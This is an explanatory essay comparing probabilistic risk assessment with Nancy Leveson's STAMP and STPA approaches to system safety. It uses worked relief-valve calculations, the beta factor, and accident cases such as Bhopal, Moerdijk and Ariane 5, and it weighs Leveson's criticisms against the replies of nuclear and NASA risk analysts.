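# STAMP and the dispute over probabilistic risk assessment

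## What probabilistic risk assessment calculates and how STAMP differs

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the likelihood of a serious accident in a complex system, such as a nuclear power station or a spacecraft. An analyst breaks the possible accidents into sequences of events, gives each event a probability, and combines the probabilities into a likelihood of loss. Some industries call it quantitative risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used it since the 1970s, and NASA and the US offshore drilling regulator have written guides to it.

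STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing it around 2000. Leveson (2011) recalls in *Engineering a Safer World* that engineers were then diligently performing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She blamed the analyses' assumption that accidents come from broken components. In STAMP, an accident happens when nothing enforces a necessary limit on the system's behaviour, which can occur even when every component is working.

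Leveson argues that PRA cannot give meaningful probabilities for accidents that arise from design flaws, software, human decisions and organisations. Risk analysts reply that their methods cover more than she acknowledges, and that people who must choose between designs need some estimate of likelihood.

### Three questions and two kinds of tree

Much of PRA rests on a definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad are the consequences? Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets.

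They objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". The formula gives the same result for one death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years, but few people would treat these as the same risk. It is still used. Siriwardana's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of training slides from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, lists the three questions and then multiplies likelihood by consequence on the next slide.

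To fill in the triplets, an analyst starts with an initiating event that disrupts the plant's normal running, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power. The analyst then draws an event tree, which the NRC's *Event tree* glossary page describes as branching on whether each plant system succeeds or fails, until every path ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. For each system in the event tree, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the next one, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small.

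Take a pressure vessel with two relief valves, either of which can vent enough gas on its own. Suppose that:

- overpressure, the initiating event, occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years;
- each valve fails to open with probability 0.01 when the pressure rises;
- the two valves fail independently of each other.

The probability that both valves fail is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Multiplying by the 0.1 overpressures a year gives 0.00001 explosions a year, or one in 100,000 years. A real PRA may have thousands of such events, but it uses the same kind of arithmetic.

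Siriwardana lists sources for a figure like the 0.01, ranging from maintenance and test logs for the actual component, through industry databases, to expert opinion. The weaker the source, the wider the uncertainty the analyst should attach. Her chart assigns an "error factor" of 3 to data on the same component in another launch vehicle and 15 to an undocumented engineering judgement. For the valve, a factor of 15 turns 0.01 into a range from below 0.001 to about 0.15. Software then draws values from such ranges several thousand times to produce a spread of possible likelihoods with a mean.

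The valve example depends mostly on the third assumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the failure of one valve doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Siriwardana warns, using almost the same case, that two valves of similar design, with the same duty and environment, will fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest. Analysts have models for estimating these common-cause failures, which the NRC defines as the failure of two or more components from a single shared cause.

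### Random and systematic failure

Some failures are random. A spring weakens or a seat corrodes, and nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick. But an engineer with records of a thousand valves can divide the number of failures by the total hours in service to get a usable failure rate. Fault trees developed around components like these.

A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the requirements, the design or a procedure, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. For example, the designer might have sized both relief valves for a slow rise in pressure, although one reaction in the vessel raises it quickly. When that reaction occurs, the vessel bursts even though both valves open on time and vent as much gas as the drawing requires. Replacing them with new valves made from the same drawing would not prevent another burst.

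If one overpressure in a hundred were of the fast kind, the chance that the valves would not prevent an explosion would be about 0.01 instead of 0.0001. The expected number of explosions would rise to about 0.001 a year, a hundred times the first answer. An analyst could not have found this increase from the failure records of the individual valves.

Software is the clearest example. Leveson's April 2026 paper *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* points out that computers do not wear out or randomly stop working. In the accidents that concern her, software does what its developers intended, but in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe.

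Systematic failures can still have a probability. The fast reaction might occur at a steady rate, in which case the explosions would too. PRA can also include such causes. NASA slides list human error, software error and common-cause failure, along with hardware failure, among the elementary events that an analyst can put into a tree. But the probability is hard to estimate, because nobody knows which conditions to count until someone notices the flaw. The sensible response then is usually to fit bigger valves, after which the old rate no longer matters.

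### Frequency and degree of belief

The word "probability" is a second source of trouble because it has at least two meanings. One is a long-run frequency, such as the share of ten thousand overpressures in which the valve sticks. The other is a degree of belief, or how confident someone should be given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick reserved "frequency" for the first and "probability" for the second.

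They gave degrees of belief a fixed scale by means of a lottery. Coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 are mixed in a basket, and one is drawn blind. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence a person feels that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. The same person can then use the scale for events that will happen only once. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives a mission to Mars as an example. An analyst can also combine the two ideas by holding a degree of belief about a frequency, and may be 90% confident, for instance, that the valve sticks in fewer than 3% of overpressures. Kaplan considered this combined form the most general and the most useful of the three.

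On this view, a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probability. Kaplan and Garrick define statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling the lack of it. The analyst starts from a prior estimate and revises it as evidence arrives, using Bayes' theorem, which reweights each possibility according to how likely it made the observed evidence. They add that two rational people with identical evidence must reach identical probabilities, so the result does not depend on anyone's personality. This claim is about ideal reasoners, and whether teams of working engineers come close to it is an empirical question.

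This programme has most difficulty with scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's 1975 assessment of American reactors, argued that the list of possible accidents is endless, that any analysis is finite, and that the danger lies in what the analysts left out. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and proposed adding a category called "other" to the list, with its own probability. They observed that there is always some evidence about this category, because none of the accidents in it has happened yet.

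That evidence can rule out high accident rates, but it does little to distinguish between low ones. Suppose an industry has run for 1,000 plant-years without an unlisted accident. If such accidents really came at a rate of one in 100 plant-years, the chance of such a record would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so the record all but rules that rate out. At one in 10,000 the chance would be 0.90, and at one in a million it would be 0.999, so the record gives little reason to prefer either of these rates, though one is a hundred times the other. Kaplan reached the same conclusion about laboratory animals. If a hundred mice take a low dose and none falls ill, the experimenter can rule out high illness rates but learns little about what the true rate is. For very rare accidents, the number on the "other" line depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

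Kaplan and Garrick also argued that the analysis of every alternative is incomplete, so incompleteness cannot count against reactors in particular. This argument seems hasty, because a novel design probably has more unlisted ways to fail than one with fifty years of service. In a later paper, Garrick himself wrote that incompleteness stands out above all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis.

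Regulators make correspondingly modest claims for the results. The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2017) tells offshore drillers in its PRA guide that nobody can in general prove that a complex real system's risk is below a given threshold. At the NRC, PRA results inform decisions but are never their sole basis, according to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*.

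### Safety as a control problem

STAMP begins with safety constraints, which are limits on the system's behaviour that must hold to prevent a loss. For the vessel, one constraint could be that the pressure never exceeds a stated value. The engineer must make sure that something enforces that limit at all times, and a stuck valve is only one way enforcement can fail.

This enforcement happens in control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, issues commands. An actuator, such as a valve, carries them out on the controlled process, and sensors report back to the controller. The controller uses these reports to maintain a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process, and bases its commands on that model. The model may be a person's mental picture or a few variables stored in a computer. When it is wrong, a competent operator or a correctly running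 program can issue a command that is reasonable given the available information but has disastrous results. The loops form a hierarchy in which managers control operators through training and procedures, and regulators control companies through inspections. The process model at each level can go out of date.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, is one of Leveson's main examples. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace the catalyst. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets, but it did react, and gas began to build up. A protection system then closed, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses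 that every protective device worked as designed until the vessels burst.

The false belief about ethylbenzene came from tests that had once shown the catalyst to be inert. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the start-up was going too slowly and added heat.

A PRA of the reactor could have included this accident only if someone had listed the reaction as an initiating event, and the designers thought the reaction was impossible. An STPA team that shared their belief might have missed it too. But analysts can ask what happens when the protection system shuts the vent while gas is still forming without knowing where the gas comes from, and STAMP directs them towards such questions. One accident examined in hindsight can show that such cases exist, but not how common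 they are compared with ordinary breakdowns, which Leveson agrees still cause many losses.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) summarizes its four steps. To apply them to the same vessel, suppose a computer reads a pressure sensor and commands the two relief valves to open.

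1. **Identify the losses and hazards.** The losses are deaths and the destruction of the plant. The hazard is pressure above the vessel's limit, and the safety constraint is that the pressure must stay below it.
2. **Model the control structure.** The analyst draws the computer, the valves, the sensor and the vessel, then adds the operators who can override the computer, the maintenance crew, and the managers who set the crew's schedule.
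3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** These are commands that lead to a hazard in some context, and a fixed set of phrases prompts the search. The computer might not give the "open" command when the pressure nears the limit. It might give the command while people are working beside the vent, which exposes a second hazard that the first step must then include. It might give it too late for the valves to catch a fast rise, or stop it too soon, before the pressure has come down.
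4. **Identify the scenarios that could cause them.** Perhaps the sensor has stuck at a normal reading, so that the computer's process model is wrong. Perhaps a programmer added a rule that shuts the vent when the liquid level is high, as at Moerdijk. Or the maintenance crew has closed off both valves for testing, and the computer has no means of knowing.

A fault tree would normally include the stuck sensor. It could include the other scenarios if the analyst thought of them, but a tree of component failures does little to prompt the analyst to look for a rule that works exactly as written. The STPA team derives a requirement from each scenario, such as an interlock that stops the crew from isolating both valves at once.

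None of the four steps uses likelihood. Leveson defines risk in STAMP by how effectively the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability of failure. The analyst therefore doesn't have to invent a number for the programmer's mistake. But a plant manager with forty scenarios and money for ten changes has no obvious way to choose among them. A PRA would at least rank the scenarios, though using numbers of uneven quality.

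Kaplan and Garrick insisted that the purpose of quantifying risk is always to inform a decision, which gives a fair standard for judging both methods. A probability is useful if people decide better with it than without it, and it doesn't have to be exact or a long-run frequency to meet that standard. For which causes of accidents can an analyst supply a useful probability, and what should engineers and regulators do about the other causes?

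## Leveson's argument and the relief valve explosion

Leveson's case against PRA takes up about three pages of *Engineering a Safer World*, and her main example is an explosion in an Air Force system. An operator protected the system from overpressure by commanding a relief valve to open. The designers had added a second valve in case the first stuck, but the operator had to notice that the first was still shut and then command the second to open.

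The operator commanded the first valve to open. The position indicator and the "open" light both came on, but the valve stayed shut. The operator believed it was open, so he or she did not open the backup, and the system exploded. Investigators found that the indicator circuit sensed only whether power was present at the valve, so the lights would have come on whether or not the valve opened.

Analysts had earlier done an extensive PRA of this design. They judged it improbable that both valves would fail together, and Leveson agrees, but the explosion required only one valve to fail.

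### The two-valve sum with a misleading light

Leveson gives no failure rates, so this example uses the earlier figures for the pressure vessel, in which each valve sticks with probability 0.01 and both stick with probability 0.0001. The chance that no gas escapes is the chance that the first valve sticks multiplied by the chance that the second stays shut when the first has stuck. With the misleading light, the operator never opens the second valve, so this product is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, a hundred times the chance that both valves stick. If the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, the average interval between explosions falls from 100,000 years to 1,000.

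The flaw matters even if the light misleads the operator only some of the time. If a pressure gauge alerted the operator to half of the stuck valves, the figure would still be about 0.005. A more reliable backup valve would do almost nothing, because nobody opens it.

PRA can represent all of this. A fault tree starting from "no gas escapes" would need a branch for a backup valve that nobody opens, and that branch would lead to the indicator light. The analysts would still have had to ask what the light sensed.

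Leveson writes that the probability of the wiring error was not quantifiable. That seems too strong, because she also describes this kind of wiring as common and as a contributor to a surprising number of accidents. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, an indicator showed only that a discharge valve had received the signal to close, when the valve was actually stuck open. An analyst who knew of such cases could have put, say, a 5% chance on the Air Force panel having the same flaw. The chance of no relief would then be 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 0.0006, six times the original answer.

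The 5% is a guess, but leaving the flaw out of the calculation amounts to guessing 0%. Leveson's point is roughly that an analyst worried enough to assign the flaw a 5% probability would probably trace the wire instead.

### False independence at Bhopal

Leveson's most general complaint is that analysts multiply small probabilities as if the events were independent, which gives impossibly small numbers. She calls this the "Titanic coincidence", a term she credits to the operations researcher Robert Machol. The *Titanic*'s captain was going too fast, the crew kept a poor watch and held no lifeboat drills, the ship carried too few lifeboats, and the radio operator on a nearby ship was asleep. Leveson argues that a belief in the ship's unsinkability most likely contributed to all of these except the sleeping operator. Nightfall hid the iceberg and was also a reason the operator was asleep. Multiplying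 the five probabilities ignores these connections and makes the disaster look like extraordinary bad luck.

She makes the same argument about Bhopal, India, where a Union Carbide chemical plant released an estimated 40 tons of toxic methyl isocyanate in December 1984. The gas killed 2,000 people and injured 200,000, by conservative estimates. Five kinds of protection were out of operation at once: a scrubber to neutralize escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it, water sprays to knock it down, a refrigeration unit to keep the stored liquid cold, and various monitoring instruments. Leveson thinks analysts conducting a PRA would most likely have treated these as independent failures and dismissed the combination as too unlikely to consider, but she doesn't cite an actual PRA of the plant.

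To illustrate how large the error could be, suppose each of the five safeguards is out of service 10% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then be out at once with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or about five minutes a year.

Now suppose that management cuts costs severely 5% of the time, and that each safeguard is out 80% of the time during those periods. Each safeguard must then be out about 6.3% of the time under normal management to keep its overall average at 10%. The chance that all five are out is now 0.05 × 0.8⁵ + 0.95 × 0.063⁵, or about 0.016. The second term is about one in a million, so nearly all of the total comes from the cost-cutting periods.

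| Illustrative figures | Independent outages | Occasional cost-cutting regime |
|---|---|---|
| One given safeguard out | 10% | 10% |
| Two given safeguards out together | 1% | 3.6% |
| All five out together | 0.001% (5 minutes a year) | 1.6% (6 days a year) |

The joint figure rises about 1,600-fold, but each safeguard's maintenance record averages out the same in both cases. An analyst who looked up each failure rate separately could not tell which kind of plant this was. This sort of dependence can be measured if someone records when two safeguards are out together.

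The 5% is harder to estimate because nobody records cost-cutting regimes, and the joint probability rises almost in proportion to it. But even if the probability of such a regime were only 0.1%, the joint probability would be about 0.0003, more than thirty times the figure obtained by assuming independence. An analyst can therefore be very unsure how likely a cost-cutting regime is and still know that the independent figure is far too low.

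Including the regime in the calculation also changes which remedy it favors. If the outages were independent, a sixth safeguard of the same kind would cut the joint probability by a factor of ten. With the regime, the sixth safeguard would cut it by only a fifth, whereas halving the chance of such a regime would halve it. The calculation therefore points to the plant's managers, as Leveson does.

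The real history looks much more like the second column of figures. Demand for MIC fell sharply after 1981, and Union Carbide pressed its Indian managers to reduce their losses. They cut the maintenance and operating staff in half. They turned off the refrigeration unit to save money, although the operating manual required it to run whenever MIC was in the system. They usually stored the chemical at nearly 20°C instead of the permitted 5°C. Under the same policy, they then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C, so it no longer warned of the missing refrigeration, and stopped logging the tank temperatures.

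Some of the safeguards would have been inadequate even in full working order. The water curtain, for example, reached only 40 to 50 feet, while the gas left the vent stack 108 feet above the ground.

### What failure rates leave out

The water curtain shows why Leveson objects to building an assessment out of failure events. A design error usually enters a PRA only indirectly, through the probability of whatever failure it might cause. When a curtain sprays as high as its designers intended, the analyst has no failure to count.

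Historical data have a related problem, because a failure rate reflects the design and management of the systems it came from. Leveson gives the example of an offshore oil platform. The record of earlier decks may not apply to a new one if the builder used poorer steel to save money, or if a computer has taken over some of the control. She asks that every PRA at least describe the conditions behind its probabilities. In her 2019 article *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she adds that people usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer acceptable, so past data are a poor guide to the new one. A risk analyst could reply by widening the uncertainty range, as NASA's training slides advise for data borrowed from another vehicle. That answer is reasonable when the analyst knows how the two systems differ, but weaker when the important difference is a flaw that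 nobody has noticed.

Software may have no relevant failure rate. Leveson's lecture slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, describe Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. As a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Nothing had broken, and a second computer running the same program would presumably have made the same substitution.

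Leveson also objects to treating a person as a component that departs from procedure at a fixed rate. Even if an analyst had assigned the Air Force operator a zero probability of misreading the panel, the explosion would still have happened.

Leveson wrote in 2011 that despite many well-intentioned efforts, there was no effective way to include organizational causes, such as management decisions or a poor safety culture, in a PRA. Analysts either leave such causes out or make up a number for them. As an example, she quotes an account of a platform assessment in which an accident can start in only one of three places: the foundation, the supporting frame or the deck. But a tight budget might have led to bad steel in all three, so that a single large wave breaks them together. Analysts could keep the rule about starting points, which is mostly a bookkeeping convention, and still let the later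 failures depend on the first, but to do so they would need to suspect that the steel was bad.

Leveson thinks the most dangerous result of PRA is that a low risk estimate makes the people who read it overconfident, so they leave hidden design errors uncorrected. In April 2026, she cited the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan as an example of the wider problem with safety assurance. The accident report concluded that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for ways in which it was unsafe.

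In her slides, Leveson goes further and claims that every accident she has seen had a PRA showing that it could not happen. Even if this is literally true, it is weak evidence against PRA. A PRA gives an accident a low probability, and low-probability events do occur somewhere if enough plants are running. If analysts correctly assess 10,000 plants at one accident in 10,000 years each, about one plant a year will have an accident, and each time its PRA will have rated the accident as very unlikely. Testing the method would require comparing the number of accidents across all the assessed plants with the number that the analysts predicted.

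### Poor practice or an impossible task

Some of these complaints are about how people use PRA, and others are about whether it could ever assess risk adequately. Leveson tends to treat the two as one, but they need different evidence.

Analysts sometimes assume that events are independent when they aren't, borrow data without checking where they came from, or treat a number as though it covered causes they never examined. These are mostly faults of practice, and I would put the Air Force wiring in the same group, since anyone could have traced the circuit.

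No number of badly done PRAs can show that a good one is impossible. But they still matter to a regulator, who has to rely on the assessments that ordinary engineers produce under a deadline. User error is a weak defence of a method that makes the error easy to commit.

The claims about what is impossible concern hidden design flaws, software, complex human decisions and organizations. Leveson gives the general reasoning in *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare and other complex systems. Engineers can study a system by taking it apart if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. They can use statistics if the parts are regular and random enough for averages to be meaningful. She argues that complex social and technical systems are too interdependent to take apart, and often too organized for averages to describe. Bhopal fits this argument well, because the same managers had produced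 several of the outages there, so the outages were not a random sample.

This is a good argument against treating past outage rates as frequencies that will continue. It doesn't rule out probability as a degree of belief, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, since a person can be 5% confident that a plant's owners will start cutting its maintenance. Such beliefs need to be informative to be useful, and people can test whether they are. Leveson's slides cite two evaluations in which PRA results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. If errors of that size are normal, they could obscure even the 1,600-fold difference in the Bhopal illustration.

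### Fixing a flaw instead of measuring it

Leveson writes that when analysts understand design flaws well enough to measure them, "it would be better to fix them than to try to measure them". This is plainly right for the indicator light. A switch that senses the valve's position is cheap compared with an explosion, so no plausible probability would justify keeping the old circuit.

The advice doesn't help with undiscovered flaws. Before all of a plant's flaws are known, someone has to decide whether it may start up and how close to it people may live. Engineers can prepare for unknown flaws without estimating their probability, for instance by adding a relief device that works without a command. But how much to spend on such precautions depends on how likely the flaws are, and even the crude 5% allowance for a miswired panel made the two-valve design look six times worse.

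It also does not settle which expensive fix should come first. After several incidents with the Airbus A300, a service bulletin offered airlines a modification to its flight control computers, but labelled it "recommended" rather than "mandatory". China Airlines decided the change was not urgent and put it off until the computers next needed repair. One of its A300s then crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 people. Leveson blames the label, which she traces to investigators' failure to name the computers as a cause of the earlier incidents. That is plausible, but the airline already knew about the problem and the remedy. It misjudged the urgency, which depends largely on how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

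A rough estimate can be enough to decide which flaw to fix first. Suppose a company can afford only one of two equally expensive fixes this year. Its analysts estimate that one flaw will cause 0.001 explosions a year and the other 0.00001. Even if each estimate were wrong by almost a factor of ten, in opposite directions, the company would still be right to start with the first flaw. If the estimates were 0.001 and 0.0005, errors of that size would make the ranking nearly worthless. An estimate that is too low can also do harm by giving a reluctant company a reason to wait.

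At Bhopal, either approach would have needed managers who acted on its findings. Two years before the release, a Union Carbide audit team had reported leaking valves, bad pressure gauges and workers cleaning filters without the metal discs that back up a closed valve. The team also recommended a more capable water curtain. According to Leveson, nobody made any of the recommended changes or checked whether they had been made.

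### How much of PRA Leveson rejects

Leveson's position varies between works. In the slides, she states flatly that PRA doesn't work for software, new technology or new designs. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she concludes more mildly that there may be better ways than PRA to understand and communicate risk. She supports this conclusion partly by pointing out that people have trouble interpreting probabilities, which would be a problem even if the numbers were right.

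In her 2019 article, Leveson also accepts that engineers can compute how much redundancy reduces the likelihood of an identified hardware failure, yet she calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". The two statements are compatible if the second is about the likelihood of a whole accident, since she adds that hardware failures are only some of the causes that STPA can find. On this reading, she would accept multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 for two valves that wear out independently, but not presenting the product as the risk of an explosion.

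*Safety-III* is even more conciliatory. Leveson writes there that systems theory is meant to augment statistical methods, not replace them, and she describes the accuracy of calculated risk figures only as "controversial".

In her April 2026 paper, Leveson presents the new approach as an extension of the old assumptions about accidents. Engineers must still control component failures, but also the other causes, and she thinks better quantification alone will not achieve this. She defines risk by the strength of those controls.

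This definition works well for the Air Force system. An assessor could see without a failure rate that the backup valve was a weak control, because the operator had no accurate feedback about the first valve. The definition also works well for Bhopal in the years before the accident. The controls were clearly weakening with the refrigeration off, the alarm reset and half the staff gone, but analysts who kept using the original failure rates would have calculated the same risk every year.

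It works less well for comparing two controls of the same kind. Suppose two relief valves have the same place in the same control loop, but one sticks once in a hundred demands and the other once in a thousand. The second is more powerful only because it fails less often, so an engineer needs the failure rate to measure its power. For controls without a usable rate, such as training or a software interlock, Leveson proposes ranking them by type and using the rank to estimate likelihood. She acknowledges that this assumes higher-ranked controls make hazards less likely.

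## The reply from nuclear and NASA risk analysts

In 2001 Jack Crawford, a retired British Army colonel who had worked on weapons safety for 17 years, attacked PRA in the *Journal of System Safety*. Three risk analysts, two at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation and one at NASA headquarters, answered his article, *What's Wrong with the Numbers?*, point by point in *From Our Readers* (Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos, 2002). They never mention Leveson, but Crawford cites her 1995 book *Safeware*, and his main objections overlap with hers. He thinks analysts overlook accidents in which every part works as designed, and ignore management because they can't measure it.

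His most striking case comes from his own work. The designers of a weapon system borrowed an electromechanical device that had an excellent record elsewhere, and predicted about nine mechanical failures in a billion hours of operation. When they tested a system containing four of the devices, two mechanical failures occurred before the devices had run for a combined hour, both of kinds that the analysis had not considered. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two failures in an hour would have been about 4 in 10¹⁷.

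Crawford also cites the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Before launch, the estimated probability of success was 98.5%. The inquiry did not report any component departing from its design, and Crawford argues that the real probability of success was zero.

Vesely and colleagues reply that one failure is too little data for comparing predicted causes with actual ones. They would rather test PRA on precursors, events that go part of the way towards an accident and happen often enough to be counted. But a single failure can still be evidence against an estimate. The explosion was twenty times as likely if the chance of failure was 30% than if it was 1.5%, so it should shift the odds between those two figures by a factor of twenty in favour of 30%. The weapon test is far stronger evidence against the prediction made for it. These cases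 can't show how often PRA goes wrong, because Crawford picked them for having gone badly. The one systematic test he could find compared predicted and observed reliability for nuclear plant equipment, and the agreement was reasonably good. He objects that it covered equipment failures, which are easier to predict than accidents.

Later analysts gave a good reason to distrust a figure like 98.5% for a first flight. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, report that the first few flights of a new launch technology are relatively risky because of failure modes that nobody knew about or took seriously enough. Unless a new launcher is atypical, they expect a real chance of at least one failure in its first several flights. An engineer who knew this history could have doubted the Ariane estimate without knowing what was wrong with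 the rocket.

### Systems that run but do not do their job

Vesely and colleagues concede much of Crawford's point about accidents in which no part breaks. They distinguish a failure to operate, in which too few components run, from a failure to function, in which everything runs but the system doesn't do its job. For example, an air conditioner may run without cooling the control room, or a booster rocket may fire with too little thrust to reach orbit. They acknowledge that most PRAs model only failures to operate. They consider such a PRA credible for a system that has already worked, or for a copy of one. For a new system, they say, the analysts must state which kind of failure they have covered.

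PRA can nevertheless include failures to function, and many nuclear PRAs do. Their analysts model how quickly safety systems and operators respond, whether steam will stop a pump from working, and whether a valve can close against the pressures and flows of an accident. To do this, they replace the usual choice between "works" and "fails" with continuous quantities. For the pressure vessel, an analyst would estimate how fast gas might form in an overpressure and compare this with how fast the valves can vent it. If the valves can vent 10 kilograms a second and 1% of overpressures produce gas faster than that, the vessel will burst in at least 1% of overpressures, however reliable the valves are.

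This is a good answer to the claim that PRA can count only component failures. But the analyst has to include the gas rate from the fast reaction among the possible rates, and the designers at Moerdijk would not have done so. The method works best when engineers know which quantity matters and are unsure only of its value, as with a rocket's thrust.

Crawford had also found few accidents that came from random failures. A dozen people at a meeting in the UK Ministry of Defence could think of only one example, and a British government booklet on 34 control system failures attributed none of them to random hardware failure. Vesely and colleagues explain that failures are "random" if a probability distribution can describe the pattern of failure times, so a random failure can still have a cause. This clarifies the term but doesn't refute Crawford's observation. However, counts of accidents leave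 out the ones that redundant equipment prevented, and Crawford allows that PRA may have helped make random failures a rare cause of accidents.

### The beta factor

Crawford accepts that analysts sometimes adjust for dependence between failures, but he calls the adjustments "fudge factors". He writes that they move the numbers in the right direction but are arbitrary and no substitute for understanding how the parts depend on each other. He includes in this criticism the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with its redundant counterparts. Vesely and colleagues reply that analysts estimate beta factors from actual shared failures, and that the NRC has put significant effort into collecting the data.

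Suppose plants that install their valves in pairs have recorded 200 valve failures. In 180 cases one valve failed alone, and the other 20 failures came from ten events that each disabled both valves. The beta factor is then 20/200, or 10%.

Each of the pressure vessel's two valves fails with probability 0.01. A beta factor of 10% splits this into 0.001 for shared failures and 0.009 for separate ones. Both valves fail if a shared failure occurs or if each fails separately, so the probability that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 calculated by assuming independence. With an overpressure every ten years, the average interval between explosions falls from 100,000 years to about 9,000.

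| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that every valve fails |
|---|---|
| Two valves, independent | 0.0001 |
| Two valves, beta factor 10% | 0.0011 |
| Three valves, beta factor 10% | 0.0010 |
| Two valves of different designs, beta factor 2% | 0.0003 |

The table assumes that one shared cause disables all the valves at once. A third identical valve is then almost useless, but changing one of the two valves to a different design makes the result nearly four times better if it cuts the beta factor to 2%. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected the third valve to improve the result a hundredfold. So even a rough beta factor can lead to a better decision.

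The beta factor is also roughly the chance that the second valve fails when the first has. In the Air Force system that chance was 1, because the misleading light stopped the operator from opening the backup. Nobody would have estimated a figure near 1 from records of valve failures, since the backup valve itself was not at fault. The same is true of two valves that are both too small for the fast reaction.

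Past records do include some design errors. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, lists poor design among the causes of common-cause failure, along with poor manufacturing and maintenance. A beta factor of 10% is therefore an average over many designs, a few of them badly flawed. It might predict the number of double failures across a hundred plants well but be far too low for one plant with a new flaw. Vesely and colleagues add that when shared failures contribute a lot to the risk, analysts look for specific causes and ways to protect against them. This search provides the understanding Crawford asked for, but it starts only after the calculations have shown a problem.

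### Uncertainty ranges and rankings

Crawford's examples are all single numbers, including a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁴ that a mine's fuze would go off too early. Vesely and colleagues say that a PRA reporting only a single value is inadequate and that a decision-maker who relies on one is misinformed. They write that the range of values in a well-performed PRA often spans a factor of 10 or more where there are gaps in knowledge.

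A range would have made the mine's designers look less foolish, but it might not have helped the Air Force. Using the illustrative rates, the analysts put the probability of both valves sticking at 0.0001. A tenfold allowance raises that to 0.001, still a tenth of the 0.01 that resulted from the misleading light. Vesely and colleagues intend the range to cover doubts about the model as well as the data, but analysts who had no doubts about the light would not have widened the range to allow for it.

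The analysts have more confidence in the ranking of the contributors to risk than in the total. This is plausible because an error that affects several contributors equally leaves their order unchanged. For example, if an analyst has set every human error probability three times too low, correcting them all changes the total but not the order of the human errors. An error that affects only one contributor can change the ranking, so when an analyst ranks a well-measured valve against a guess about a software flaw, the ranking is as uncertain as the guess.

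The Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units show how ranking scenarios by probability can help managers focus on fewer of them. Apostolakis (2004), in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, reports that engineers using a traditional qualitative method identified 313 hazard scenarios in the units and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. An early quantitative assessment then attributed 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were missing from the critical list. A plant manager with forty STPA scenarios and money for ten changes would want a similar ranking.

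However, the 99% is a share of the modeled risk, and nobody can tell from this example what share of the real risk those 20 scenarios made up. Such a ranking would have omitted the two unexpected failures in Crawford's weapon test.

Crawford's conclusion is surprisingly close to this. He would keep the method for comparing designs and finding weak points, and says he learned a lot by investigating questions he had about the numbers. He would drop only the "P", for "probabilistic", unless someone can show that the numbers are probabilities of future events.

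### When the assumptions lapse

Crawford observes that analysts don't always state their assumptions and that people later forget them, so nobody notices when one stops being true. A long period without accidents can make this worse, because the calculated risk falls while the people running the plant may be growing complacent. Vesely and colleagues answer that a PRA applies only within its assumptions, and that using it after they stop being true is a misuse of the method. They say the NRC reviews nuclear plants to check that the assumptions still hold and acts when they don't.

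The logic is sound, but it can leave most of the risk out of the calculation. In the earlier illustration of Bhopal, all five safeguards were out of service at the same time about a millionth of the time under normal management, and about a third of the time during severe cost-cutting. A PRA based on normal management would have missed nearly all of the plant's risk, even though it would have been correct for 95% of the plant's life.

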